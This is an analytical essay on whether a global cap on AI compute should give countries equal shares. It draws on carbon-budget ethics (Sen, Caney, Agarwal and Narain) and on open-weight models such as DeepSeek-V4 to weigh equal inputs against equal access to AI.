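# Equal national shares of AI compute when AI models can be copied: should fairness attach to inputs or to access?

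## The question and the terms it uses

Proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide sometimes borrow an approach from climate policy, in which countries agree on a total limit and divide it among themselves. For AI, they would usually divide compute, meaning the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) that developers need to train and run AI models. Once one country has trained a model, all the others can use it, which is not true of a tonne of carbon dioxide. This difference matters when judging whether equal national shares, which seem the obvious starting point, are fair. If people everywhere can use the model on the same terms, what would the other countries gain from an equal right to train?

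Someone who cares only about what people can do with AI might answer that they gain nothing and pay to repeat the work. Others might see a great deal to gain because they care about who decides how the model behaves, or whether it will still be available next year. The two sides may have different parts of AI in mind, so it helps to separate those parts.

### Training a model and running it

Training is the costly process that produces a model before its release. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies of it. Writing the book takes months of concentrated effort and costs the same however many people read it, while the cost of printing grows with the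 number of readers.

In the same comparison, the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, correspond to the finished manuscript. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, much as anyone with the manuscript and a press can print the book. Compute corresponds to the labour and machinery, though AI is simpler than publishing because much the same kind of chip does both the writing and the printing. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a reader can reopen a printed book without anyone printing it again, while a model uses compute for every answer. Inference is therefore closer to printing a new copy for each reading.

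The fixed cost of training is large and rising. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo that urges mid-sized economies to build a leading model together, projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. It projected that the leading cluster of machines would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. These costs don't depend on how many users a country has, so a country of five million people training such a model alone would pay as much as a country of five hundred million.

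### Rival goods and excludable goods

Economists sort goods by two properties that are easy to confuse, rivalry and excludability. A good is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Excludability depends on law, secrecy and technique, so it can change even when the good does not.

A tonne of emissions under a climate ceiling is rival, because once one country has emitted it, no other country can. How excludable it is depends on the rules in force. Nobody can fence off the atmosphere, but a government can make emitting excludable by issuing permits and fining anyone who emits without one. A published theorem is neither rival nor excludable, since a million people can use it without leaving less for anyone else, and the mathematician who proved it cannot stop them.

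A model behind a paid interface is partly non-rival, because answering a question doesn't use up the weights, although it does take some compute. The model is also fully excludable, because the company that holds the weights can refuse access to anyone, and companies do refuse it to whole countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists the countries excluded as of January 2025. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, North Korea, Iran, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, and Anthropic did not offer Claude in those seven countries, Libya or Myanmar.

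An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, subject to a licence. It lies close to the theorem on both scales but falls short of it, because the licence can forbid some uses and the model needs chips to run. Meta's terms for its Llama models, for example, rule out most military applications, as Abecassis and colleagues point out. But a copy on a server in Nairobi takes nothing away from a copy on a server in Lima. A paid model and an open-weight model could even have identical weights and differ only in the developer's decision to publish them.

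### What a cap would divide

A global compute cap would be an agreed worldwide limit on the compute used for AI, or for some kinds of AI. A national compute share would be the part of that cap, or of the world's compute, that one country is entitled to use. No such cap exists, so no country holds a share of one. The national percentages in the press describe which countries have the chips and don't reflect any entitlement.

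What a cap covers would matter as much as how high it is. A cap on training compute would limit how many models developers could train, but not how many copies could be run. Extending the cap to all AI compute would limit running copies too, and so would affect countries that had never meant to train a model.

"Equal" can also mean equal by country or equal by population. The United Nations has 193 member states, so an equal division by country would give each about half a percent, the same for Tuvalu as for India. Dividing by population would give India roughly 18% and the United States roughly 4%. Either division would be very different from the current distribution of chips.

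### Who has the compute now

A national figure can count chips by location (those inside a country's borders) or by ownership (those belonging to companies based there). Most of the figures in circulation trace back to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures compute in H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, it divides each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, and multiplies the result by the number of chips.

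Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest count by location, uses customs records to estimate where AI compute has ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the newest count by ownership, assigns chips to companies as of the end of 2025. An older split, which Abecassis and colleagues date to October 2025, is still widely used. Li's *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan's rather different numbers.

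| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Location of AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Ownership at the end of 2025 | over 70%, for five companies alone | just over 5% | no total given |
| Abecassis and colleagues, for October 2025 | Location, though worded as control | about 75% | 15% | 5%, given as the EU |
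| Li, September 2026 | "Global computing capacity", apparently wider than AI | 46% | 21% | 33% |

The October 2025 split deserves the most caution. Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States "controls" three quarters of the world's AI compute, and the OECD article attributes that control to American firms. But the data the memo links to measure how much compute Epoch AI found in each country as of May 2025, not who controls it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) advises reading the dataset's numbers for China as lower bounds.

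The European figure is weaker still. The memo's text gives the European Union 5%, but its chart has no bar for the EU. The chart does have a bar for the G7 group of rich democracies without the United States, at 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. That bar is about the right size to be the source of the 5%, but the group includes Japan, Canada and Britain and leaves out most EU members. The 5% is therefore probably not a measurement of Europe's share, although that share is small on any of these counts.

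The 2026 count by location has a broader base because it follows trade in chips instead of listing known clusters. It covers 2022 to June 2026, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), and the remaining 18% is shared by every country other than the United States and China. China's 10% share already includes the chips it makes for itself. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), adds that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but a smaller share of compute because many of its chips are slower models. The report wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington, so its two additional figures deserve less weight than the headline ones. Even so, a treaty that divided chips would treat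 China quite differently from one that divided computing power.

The American share by ownership must be higher than the table shows, because the 70% counts only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to about five million H100s. The Chinese figure is also too low, because it omits chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's figures imply a world total of about twenty million, so the median estimate would raise China's share from about 5% to about 8% without changing the ranking.

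Neither way of counting shows who uses the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the compute they train and run their models on; they rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore treats use as a separate quantity to estimate, alongside total compute and ownership. The two counts also don't show what a government can control. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, which runs from raw materials to finished services, but find only one position on Swiss soil. Vietnam, by contrast, has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. They conclude that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

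Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Norway and rents it to a developer in Paris. The compute is Norwegian by location, American by ownership and French by use. Negotiators allocating national compute shares would have to choose one of these criteria before they could tell whether a country had exceeded its share.

### What countries can share

Compute is only one of the things a country with advanced AI could share with a country without it. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, study benefit sharing, their term for deliberate efforts to spread AI's gains between countries. They sort the options by the stage at which sharing happens.

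- **Development resources** go into making a model. They include compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods.
- **Access to systems** means the ability to use a model that already exists, through an app, through a paid interface for programmers, or by downloading the weights.
- **Financial proceeds** arise once a model earns money. A government could pass on part of its tax revenue from AI, or companies could give up part of their profits or some of their equity, perhaps through a global fund.

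For the book, these would be the means to write, the printed copies and the royalties. Dennis and colleagues list compute under access as well as under development resources, presumably because a country with free use of a model's weights still needs chips to run it. A demand for equal national shares of compute can therefore be a demand for the means to train models or to run them, and the arguments for one need not support the other.

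People also want sharing for different reasons. Dennis and colleagues group the motives into economic growth and social benefit, especially in poorer countries; governments' geopolitical aims, such as winning support for safety rules or for their own foreign policy; and technological self-determination, which bears most directly on the puzzle of the equal right to train. They define technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology independently, in line with its people's values, needs and strategic interests and "without undue external influence or control".

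A country can meet some parts of the definition without meeting the others. If its citizens all use a foreign model, it has adopted the technology and may regulate it to some degree, but has not developed any of its own. The word "undue" leaves room for ordinary trade, so a country does not lose its self-determination merely by buying foreign chips. Dennis and colleagues worry that states that lead in AI could use their control of it to extract concessions, as states that control oil or financial infrastructure do now. They also worry that states without advanced AI of their own might struggle to shape or regulate foreign systems used within their borders.

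The same authors say that more sharing does not always mean more self-determination. A leading state could promise resources and later break the promise, leaving a recipient that had planned around them more exposed than before. It could also attach conditions, such as requiring the recipient not to build a competing model or to buy cloud services only from the donor's company. The size of a country's share is separate from the terms on which the country holds it.

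This report uses eight cases, from carbon budgets to nuclear fuel guarantees, to test whether fairness between countries should attach to compute, to access, or to the benefits and proceeds. The question in each case is what a country still lacks once it can use a model that someone else trained, and whether an equal share of compute would supply it.

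## Carbon emissions and what an equal share of them secures

Equal shares of carbon emissions have seemed fair to many people for over thirty years, but some philosophers who care deeply about equality have rejected them. Their reasons also bear on compute, because they concern what a share of anything is good for.

### Why equal shares appealed

The world can emit only a limited amount more carbon dioxide before warming passes a given level. CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025), a summary from Australia's national science agency, put that amount at 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C of warming, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, 38.2 billion of them from fossil sources. That one year would therefore use about a quarter of what was left for 1.5°C.

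Every tonne of greenhouse gas emitted comes out of the same global budget. Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister (2021) point out in *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* that the climate responds to the total amount of greenhouse gas, not to where people emit it. The Mary Robinson Foundation's essay series *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) describes emissions as "zero-sum globally", or in other words, rival. If nobody has a prior claim to the budget, equal division is a natural starting point, and anyone who wants more has to explain why others should have less.

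In *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, Agarwal and Narain (1991) of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi made an early and angry version of this argument. They were answering a report by the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, that ranked China and India fourth and fifth among the countries adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere.

Their complaint was largely about the Institute's arithmetic. The Institute had calculated each country's share of the world's emissions and then held the country responsible for the same share of the gas that built up in the air. But by the Institute's own figures, oceans, forests and soils absorbed 17.5 billion of the 31.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted each year. Its method in effect gave the biggest emitters the largest share of this absorption. The United States was credited with 2.5 billion tonnes and India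 with 0.6 billion, although India had 3.4 times as many people.

Agarwal and Narain divided the sinks by population instead. India had 16.2% of the world's people and emitted carbon dioxide equal to 6% of what the sinks absorbed, little more than a third of its share. The United States had 4.7% of the people and emitted 26%, more than five times its share. When they recalculated the ranking for all greenhouse gases, India and China dropped out of the top fifteen. They divided one year's absorption, which renews itself. Today's carbon budget is a total that only shrinks, but in both cases one country's use leaves less for the rest.

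The same pamphlet draws a distinction that is hard to reconcile with giving each person an equal number of tonnes. It objects to grouping methane from subsistence farmers' rice fields in West Bengal or Thailand with the exhaust of large cars in Europe and North America, calling the first "survival emissions" and the second "luxury emissions". If that difference matters, fairness depends partly on what the emissions are for, and not only on how many tonnes each person gets.

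### Where goods are made and where people use them

A second attraction of equal shares was that a country's emissions seemed a rough guide to how well its people lived. The fuel a country burns heats its own homes and runs its own factories. On this view, a country with no right to emit would go without heat and factories.

Because of trade, one country's emissions may produce goods that another country uses, as when a steel mill emits carbon dioxide to make steel for a bridge abroad. Statisticians therefore count emissions in two ways. Production-based emissions occur inside a country's borders. Our World in Data (2024) calculates consumption-based emissions by starting with production-based emissions, subtracting those from making the country's exports and adding those from making its imports. If a country emits 50 million tonnes at home, exports goods whose production emitted 10 million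 tonnes and imports goods whose production emitted 40 million, its consumption-based emissions are 80 million tonnes.

In Switzerland, emissions counted by territory and by consumption have diverged. Emissions within its borders fell from 7.6 tonnes per person in 1973 to 3.9 tonnes in 2023, according to European Commission figures in CEIC's *Switzerland Environmental*. That is below the world average of roughly 4.6 tonnes (the 2026 fossil total divided by the world's population). But Swissinfo, citing the Global Carbon Project, reports that the emissions associated with Switzerland's net imports have risen by about 30% since 2000, and that in Europe only Belgians and Maltese have a larger carbon footprint. The Swiss statistical office uses a different method and finds little change over the same period. Under a treaty that gave everyone an equal share, whether the Swiss were considered low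 or high emitters would depend on which count the negotiators chose.

Emitting and benefiting are still linked, whether emissions are counted by production or by consumption. The consumption-based count assigns the emissions from making a bridge's steel to the country whose people use the bridge, while the country with the steel mill is paid for the steel. On either count, a tonne of emissions doesn't give everyone in the world a bridge.

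### What people want from emissions

A more basic difficulty is that nobody wants emissions for their own sake. Sen (1979) gave the general form of this objection in *Equality of What?*, a lecture that was not about the climate. He criticized the American philosopher John Rawls for judging how well off people were by their holdings of "primary goods" such as liberties, opportunities and income. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in this, because Rawls considered the goods and not what they do for people.

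Sen's example was a disabled person who has the same income as everyone else but is less able to get about. A theory that considers only income leaves out this disadvantage. Sen proposed that people should have equal "basic capabilities", such as being able to move around, meet their nutritional needs, have clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. He granted that the difference between equal goods and equal capabilities would matter little if people were much alike, but they turn goods into capabilities at very different rates.

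A right to emit affects people's lives even less directly than income does. It allows a household to burn fuel to keep warm. A family in a mountain village needs more fuel than a family on a mild coast to reach the same temperature, so equal emissions allowances would leave the mountain family colder.

Hayward (2007), in *Human Rights Versus Emissions Rights*, applied a similar idea to climate policy. Some writers had called for a human right to a baseline amount of emissions, so that the poorest people could subsist. Hayward answered that there is no human right to pollute, and that the poorest have a right to secure access to the means to a decent life. He still wanted to share out an input fairly, but a much wider one that he called "ecological space", which covers the natural resources and environmental services that people can use sustainably.

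Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, broadly agrees with Hayward but thinks he makes two mistakes. First, two people with equal ecological space may still lead unequal lives because they differ in health or talent, which repeats Sen's objection. Second, where people have no other way to cook or keep warm, protecting their lives and health may require letting them emit, so human rights can support a right to emit after all.

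Caney is an egalitarian, both within countries and between them, but he objects to applying equality to emission rights alone. His first argument is that fairness concerns the whole package of goods a person has, so someone with fewer emission rights can have more of something else. He accepts that some things, such as votes, don't work this way. It would be unfair to give rich citizens fewer votes to make up for their having more money, because equal votes express equal status. Caney thinks emitting has no such meaning and can be weighed against other goods, as holidays and larger houses can.

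That argument has a limit, because extra money for clothes doesn't help someone who has no way to cook. Caney deals with this in his second argument, which is that people can often get exactly the same benefit without the emissions. Suppose one person may emit a tonne and another only three quarters of a tonne, but the second gets just as much energy because the state has paid for efficiency improvements. A strict believer in equal shares has to call this unfair, which Caney finds "very odd", since the second person can do everything the first can. Solar panels and hydroelectric dams also let people get the same energy with lower emissions. Better drainage reduces the methane from rice fields, so farmers in West Bengal can still grow the rice they need while emitting less.

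Caney would therefore start with a fair distribution of the things people are owed and derive the fair distribution of emissions from it. A clinic, for example, needs refrigeration for its vaccines and light for operations after dark. Planners can work out what emissions the clinic requires only once they know these needs and how much of the electricity has to come from fossil fuels.

### An equal share as a stand-in

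Someone can accept nearly all of this and still want equal shares as a workable stand-in, because governments can count fuel more easily than anyone could measure every person's warmth, nutrition and prospects. As long as most energy comes from fossil fuels, a country that is not allowed to emit will have little energy, and an equal share protects it from that. Negotiators may also find it easier to agree on one number than on a theory of global justice.

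Caney concedes it is "quite possible" that meeting everyone's basic needs would use up the whole carbon budget while alternatives remain scarce, which would leave nothing to divide unequally. But people's needs differ, so equal emissions shares would still leave some of them short. He also doubts that negotiating emissions separately from everything else makes agreement easier. Brazil, South Africa, India and China opposed doing so because they wanted negotiators to take their development needs into account. He notes that the treaties protecting the ozone layer combined limits on the harmful chemicals with money and substitute technologies for poorer countries.

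His other reply is that a good policy instrument need not be a principle of justice. A government may give parents vouchers that they can spend only on their children, because it doesn't trust every parent with cash. That can be sensible even if vouchers aren't what children are owed. This seems right, and it makes an equal share of emissions a reasonable stand-in, but a temporary one. In 1991, Agarwal and Narain reported that many developing countries feared a climate treaty would hold back their development by limiting the energy they could get from coal. By 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles were meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand, though clean energy was still not growing fast enough for a lasting fall in fossil emissions. An equal share of emissions protects less as clean energy becomes able to meet more of the need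 for energy.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a 2026 World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes a cap on the compute that developers use for high-stakes training runs. Developers would need permits for these runs, but those with stronger safeguards would need fewer for the same amount of compute. Christoph chose compute because cloud companies already meter and bill it by the hour, while judgements about what a model can do are harder to verify. He also warns against pushing the analogy with carbon too far, since "compute is not harm".

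Compute is easy to count, which is a reason to regulate it but not a reason to give every country the same amount. Christoph doesn't propose equal shares. The proposal, modelled on carbon markets, would auction permits to developers. Part of the proceeds would help poorer countries that now lack the means to audit and evaluate AI, but those countries wouldn't receive a share of the compute.

### Three conditions for a useful share

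The argument over carbon suggests three conditions under which an equal share of an input secures something worth having.

1. Using the input leaves less of it for others. If it didn't, there would be no need to divide it.
2. The holder's benefit follows the holder's own use. If it didn't, a country might gain as much from its neighbour's share as from its own.
3. Nothing else supplies the benefit. If something else did, a country could lose its share and be no worse off.

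Carbon fully meets the first condition and, after adjusting for trade, meets the second fairly well. How far it meets the third depends on the available technology. How far compute meets the conditions differs between training and inference.

| Condition | Carbon emissions | Compute for training | Compute for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using it leaves less for others | Yes | Yes, but the model it produces lasts | Yes, for every answer |
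| The holder's benefit follows the holder's own use | Mostly, after adjusting for trade | Not if others can use the model | Mostly, since the person who asks gets the answer |
| Nothing else supplies the benefit | Less and less true | No for using AI, perhaps yes for controlling it | Mostly yes, though a country can rent compute abroad |

Compute meets the first condition in an unusual way. A chip that is busy with one job can't do another, but it is free again when the job ends, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide, once emitted, uses up part of the budget for good. A tonne that nobody emits remains in the budget for later, but a country that leaves its chips idle can't save the unused hours.

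Whether training compute meets the third condition depends on the benefit in question. For translating a letter or checking code, a foreign model may do just as well as a domestic one. It is a poorer substitute for a government that wants control over the model or a guarantee that it can keep using it. Caney considers a similar problem with energy, and allows that an alternative source might be worse if it leaves a country dependent on an unpredictable supplier. He suggests that compensation can make up for such defects. This is plausible if the defect is a higher electricity bill, but much less so if the supply might stop.

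The conditions also test only whether a share is useful. Votes would do badly on them, since one vote hardly ever changes what a citizen gets from an election, yet nobody concludes that votes may be unequal. A government could similarly want an equal right to train models as a mark of equal standing among nations. Caney had good grounds for saying that emissions don't carry that meaning, but training compute might if the countries that train models end up making decisions that bind people everywhere else.

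### Two countries with 100 units each

Suppose two countries of equal size, Upland and Lowland, may each emit 100 units of carbon, and each unit heats and lights 10,000 homes for a year. Upland uses all its units and heats and lights a million homes. Lowland uses none and has no dams or solar panels to supply power instead.

Upland's emissions don't heat any homes in Lowland. Lowland can buy goods from Upland's factories, but it has to pay for them, and it is affected by global warming whether it buys them or not. Lowland's restraint keeps the two countries' combined emissions at 100 units instead of 200, but Upland benefits from this as much as Lowland does. By leaving its share unused, Lowland gave up heating for a million homes.

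Suppose each country instead gets 100 units of training compute. Upland spends all of its units on one model, and Lowland again does nothing. If Upland publishes the weights, or sells access everywhere on the same terms, a teacher in Lowland can use the model for anything a teacher in Upland can. Lowland will need some compute for inference, separate from its 100 training units. If Lowland had spent those training units on its own model, the world would have two models of about the same ability, and Lowland's teachers would be little better off.

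Lowland has still given something up. Upland decided which languages the model handles best and which questions it refuses, and Upland collects any fees. A Lowland government that cares about these things has a reason to train its own model, even though its teachers already have a good one.

Dividing compute equally can also leave countries unable to train a useful model alone. Suppose a model worth having takes 150 units to train. If two countries have 100 units each, neither can train one alone. Carbon has no such threshold, because each unit heats 10,000 homes however few units a country has.

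The compute example depends on Upland letting others use the model. If Upland keeps it for itself, Lowland gets nothing from those 100 units and loses out by leaving its own share unused, much as it did with carbon. Upland had no such choice with carbon. It could have sent Lowland fuel or money, but it could not have used the same tonnes to heat homes in both countries.

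## An open-weight model trained once and copied everywhere

Upland could share its model or keep it. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek chose to share. It released a preview of its DeepSeek-V4 models in April 2026 and, in August, the final weights of the largest one, V4-Pro, for anyone to download. The argument that equal shares of training compute are pointless should be strongest here.

### The argument that equal shares are pointless

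The argument has three premises.

1. Copying a trained model costs very little compared with training it.
2. Those who hold the model will share it with everyone else.
3. People value what a model does for them, and not the making of it.

Together the premises imply that a country loses nothing by giving up its right to train, and that a treaty giving every country the same right would only encourage them all to pay for the same training. The premises can hold for some countries or uses and fail for others. They concern only training, not inference.

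DeepSeek-V4 strongly supports the first premise. It is an example of the second but does not guarantee that it will hold. On the third, it provides some evidence about what users want and much less about what governments want.

### The cost of making it and the cost of copying it

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token (a fragment of text), according to DeepSeek-AI's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. A smaller version, V4-Flash, has 284 billion weights and uses 13 billion for each token.

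The best-known cost figure is for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Its training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, according to its technical report, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written research. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. This covers only the training run, so DeepSeek's total spending, including staff and earlier experiments, must have been higher.

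V4-Pro probably cost more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per token for each weight in use, which comes to about 10^25 for V4-Pro. If each chip manages 350 trillion useful calculations a second, the run would take almost eight million chip hours, which would cost roughly $15 million at the same rental price. This rough estimate leaves out the later stages of training, but even several times that amount would be small beside the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading training run of 2026.

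Copying the model takes far fewer resources still. Nvidia's installation guide *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists the download at about 832 gibibytes (roughly 893 gigabytes), which fits on a one-terabyte drive. The download takes about two hours at one gigabit a second and about four days at 20 megabits a second.

The licence hardly restricts what people can do with the copy. DeepSeek (2026) released V4's weights and code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell them if they keep the copyright notice. Unlike Meta's terms for Llama, it has no clause against military use. The licence allowed Nvidia (2026), an American chip company, to compress V4-Pro without asking its Chinese developer. Nvidia published the compressed version on 27 August, two weeks after the final weights came out. It scored 88.42% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 88.51% for the original.

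The smallest set-ups for running V4-Pro in Nvidia's guide have eight chips, either H200s in a single machine or newer GB200s across two. Training takes far more computing. Eight chips running all year provide about 70,000 chip hours, so a country with one eight-H200 machine would need about 40 years to repeat V3's training, if an hour on an H200 counts the same as an hour on an H800. The same machine could load a downloaded copy of V4-Pro in 15 to 20 minutes.

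### Use in lower-income countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which draws on the company's own usage data, estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives DeepSeek's market share as 11–14% in many African countries, including Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. These are rough estimates. The same article puts DeepSeek's share at 56% in Belarus, around 43% in Russia and around 25% in Iran, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.

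Microsoft's figures don't distinguish between people who download DeepSeek's weights and run them locally and people who use its free chatbot, which runs on the company's servers. Chatbot users depend on DeepSeek much as ChatGPT users depend on OpenAI, and they probably account for much of the African use. ClickOrlando notes that DeepSeek was often popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Microsoft adds that the chatbot doesn't require a credit card and that Huawei helped promote it. The open licence therefore explains only part of DeepSeek's popularity.

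The evidence that people build on open models is clearer. Sunflower, a service in Uganda, gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026) reports that Sunflower's developers also tested tools from Meta and Google, but built the service on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

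None of these users needed their country to have a share of the world's training compute. But free models have not made use equal. Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The gap had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months.

Having the most compute also doesn't mean that a country's people use AI the most. The United States has most of the world's AI chips but ranked 24th in AI use, with 28.3% of working-age people using it, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 64%. South Korea rose from 25th to 18th within the half-year. Microsoft attributes this partly to OpenAI's models getting better at Korean. Their scores on a Korean university entrance test rose from 16 for GPT-3.5 to 75 for GPT-4o and 100 for GPT-5. Koreans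 got a much better model in their own language without training it themselves, as one would expect from the third premise.

### What dividing the training would cost

If the three premises hold, equal shares of training compute may be worse than pointless, because using them separately would waste a great deal of compute. A simple model by Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) of Epoch AI can be used to estimate how much. They built it to explain why AI output can more than double when the number of chips doubles, not to study national shares.

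They call training compute T and inference compute I, and they make two assumptions. The first is that output rises in proportion to I, because twice as many copies of a model can do twice as much work. The second is that more inference can make up for less training, because a developer with a weaker model can let it reason for longer, or take several attempts at each answer and keep the best. If training compute falls by a factor of x, inference compute has to rise by a factor of x^c to keep output the same.

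The number c therefore measures how much extra inference is needed to make up for less training. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much inference to do the same work if c is 1, and about three times as much if c is 0.5.

Now suppose a developer cuts training from T all the way down to one unit, so that x equals T. To keep output the same, inference has to rise from I to I × T^c. But with training fixed at one unit, output is simply proportional to inference. Output from the original combination must therefore be proportional to

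I × T^c

Earlier work at Epoch AI suggests that c is around 1, although Erdil and Besiroglu stress that this is quite uncertain. If c is 1, a world with twice as many chips can double both I and T and get four times the output.

The cost of dividing compute is a deduction from their model, not a result that they give. Suppose N countries split both kinds of compute equally, and each trains its own model alone. Each country has I/N for inference and T/N for training, so its output is proportional to

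(I/N) × (T/N)^c = I × T^c / N^(1+c)

There are N such countries, so their combined output is proportional to I × T^c / N^c. Dividing the compute reduces total output by a factor of N^c.

| Countries training alone | Output left if c = 0.5 | Output left if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 32% | 10% |
| 193 | 7% | 0.5% |

The whole loss comes from dividing the training compute. If ten countries used all of T to train one model and divided only the inference compute, each would produce a tenth of I × T^c, so under this formula their total output would not fall. If they also divided T equally and trained separately, their total output would fall by nine tenths when c is 1.

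The last row of the table, for all 193 members of the United Nations, requires the trade-off between training and inference to hold over a wide range. Erdil and Besiroglu say that it usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Ten countries need one order of magnitude, and 193 need more than two. Beyond the range where the trade-off holds, no amount of inference makes up for the missing training, so some tasks would be impossible for every country.

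For easy tasks, the formula can overstate the loss. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that, for any given task, training beyond some point no longer meaningfully improves performance. If a tenth of T is enough to train an excellent translator, ten countries that split T equally can each train one, and their people will get translations as good as before. V4-Flash already matches its larger version on several tests of multi-step work, though it does worse on the more complex ones.

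The formula also counts output rather than its value to people. Anyone who lost nine tenths of their AI use would presumably give up the least valuable uses first, so they would lose less than nine tenths of the benefit.

Finally, the deduction assumes that the countries duplicate one another's work and that each uses its share alone. A right to an equal share of compute requires neither. Ten countries could pool their shares and train one model together, or nine could sell theirs to the tenth, and the loss would disappear. The formula shows the loss from training separately, which is a strong objection to a treaty that forbids countries to pool or trade their shares, but a much weaker objection to giving them equal shares.

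### Ten duplicates or ten different models

Publishing the ten models would not recover the loss if they were duplicates. Users in any of the countries could choose among all ten, but each model would have been trained with only a tenth of the compute, so the best would be no better than their own country's. Total output would stay at 10% if c is 1, or 32% if c is 0.5.

Ten different models could be worth much more. Sunflower's developers benefited from having several companies' models to compare, and allAfrica reports that Chinese models are sometimes better at African languages. If one country trained a model that was excellent at Amharic and another trained one that was excellent at crop diseases, people everywhere could use each for what it did best. In the extreme case, each model would match the big one in its own field with a tenth of the training compute, and dividing the training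 would not reduce performance in those fields.

That extreme is unlikely, because much of what a model needs is the same in every field. DeepSeek's researchers first trained a general base model on trillions of tokens. From this they made separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' abilities. As a compromise, countries could similarly share a base model and specialise afterwards. They would then repeat only the later stages, and the loss would depend on how much of the total compute those stages took.

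### The models that stay closed

The strongest models are still closed, meaning that their developers don't release the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in days by taking each leading open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability and finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

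The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it then grew by a day for each day without a better open-weight release. Earlier lags at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, using its own index. Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of test questions, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they can see, so the private tests may better show how the models compare on new tasks.

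These figures compare only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is longer.

A lag in days also doesn't show how much models improve in that time. By Raschka's estimate, Kimi was about three months ahead of Ergo, and it scored 14 points higher on the index. It was also about three months behind the closed models, but it scored 31 points lower than the best of them, Claude Fable 5.2. If points on the index mean roughly the same at every level, a three-month delay can leave a country twice as far behind in ability at one time as at another.

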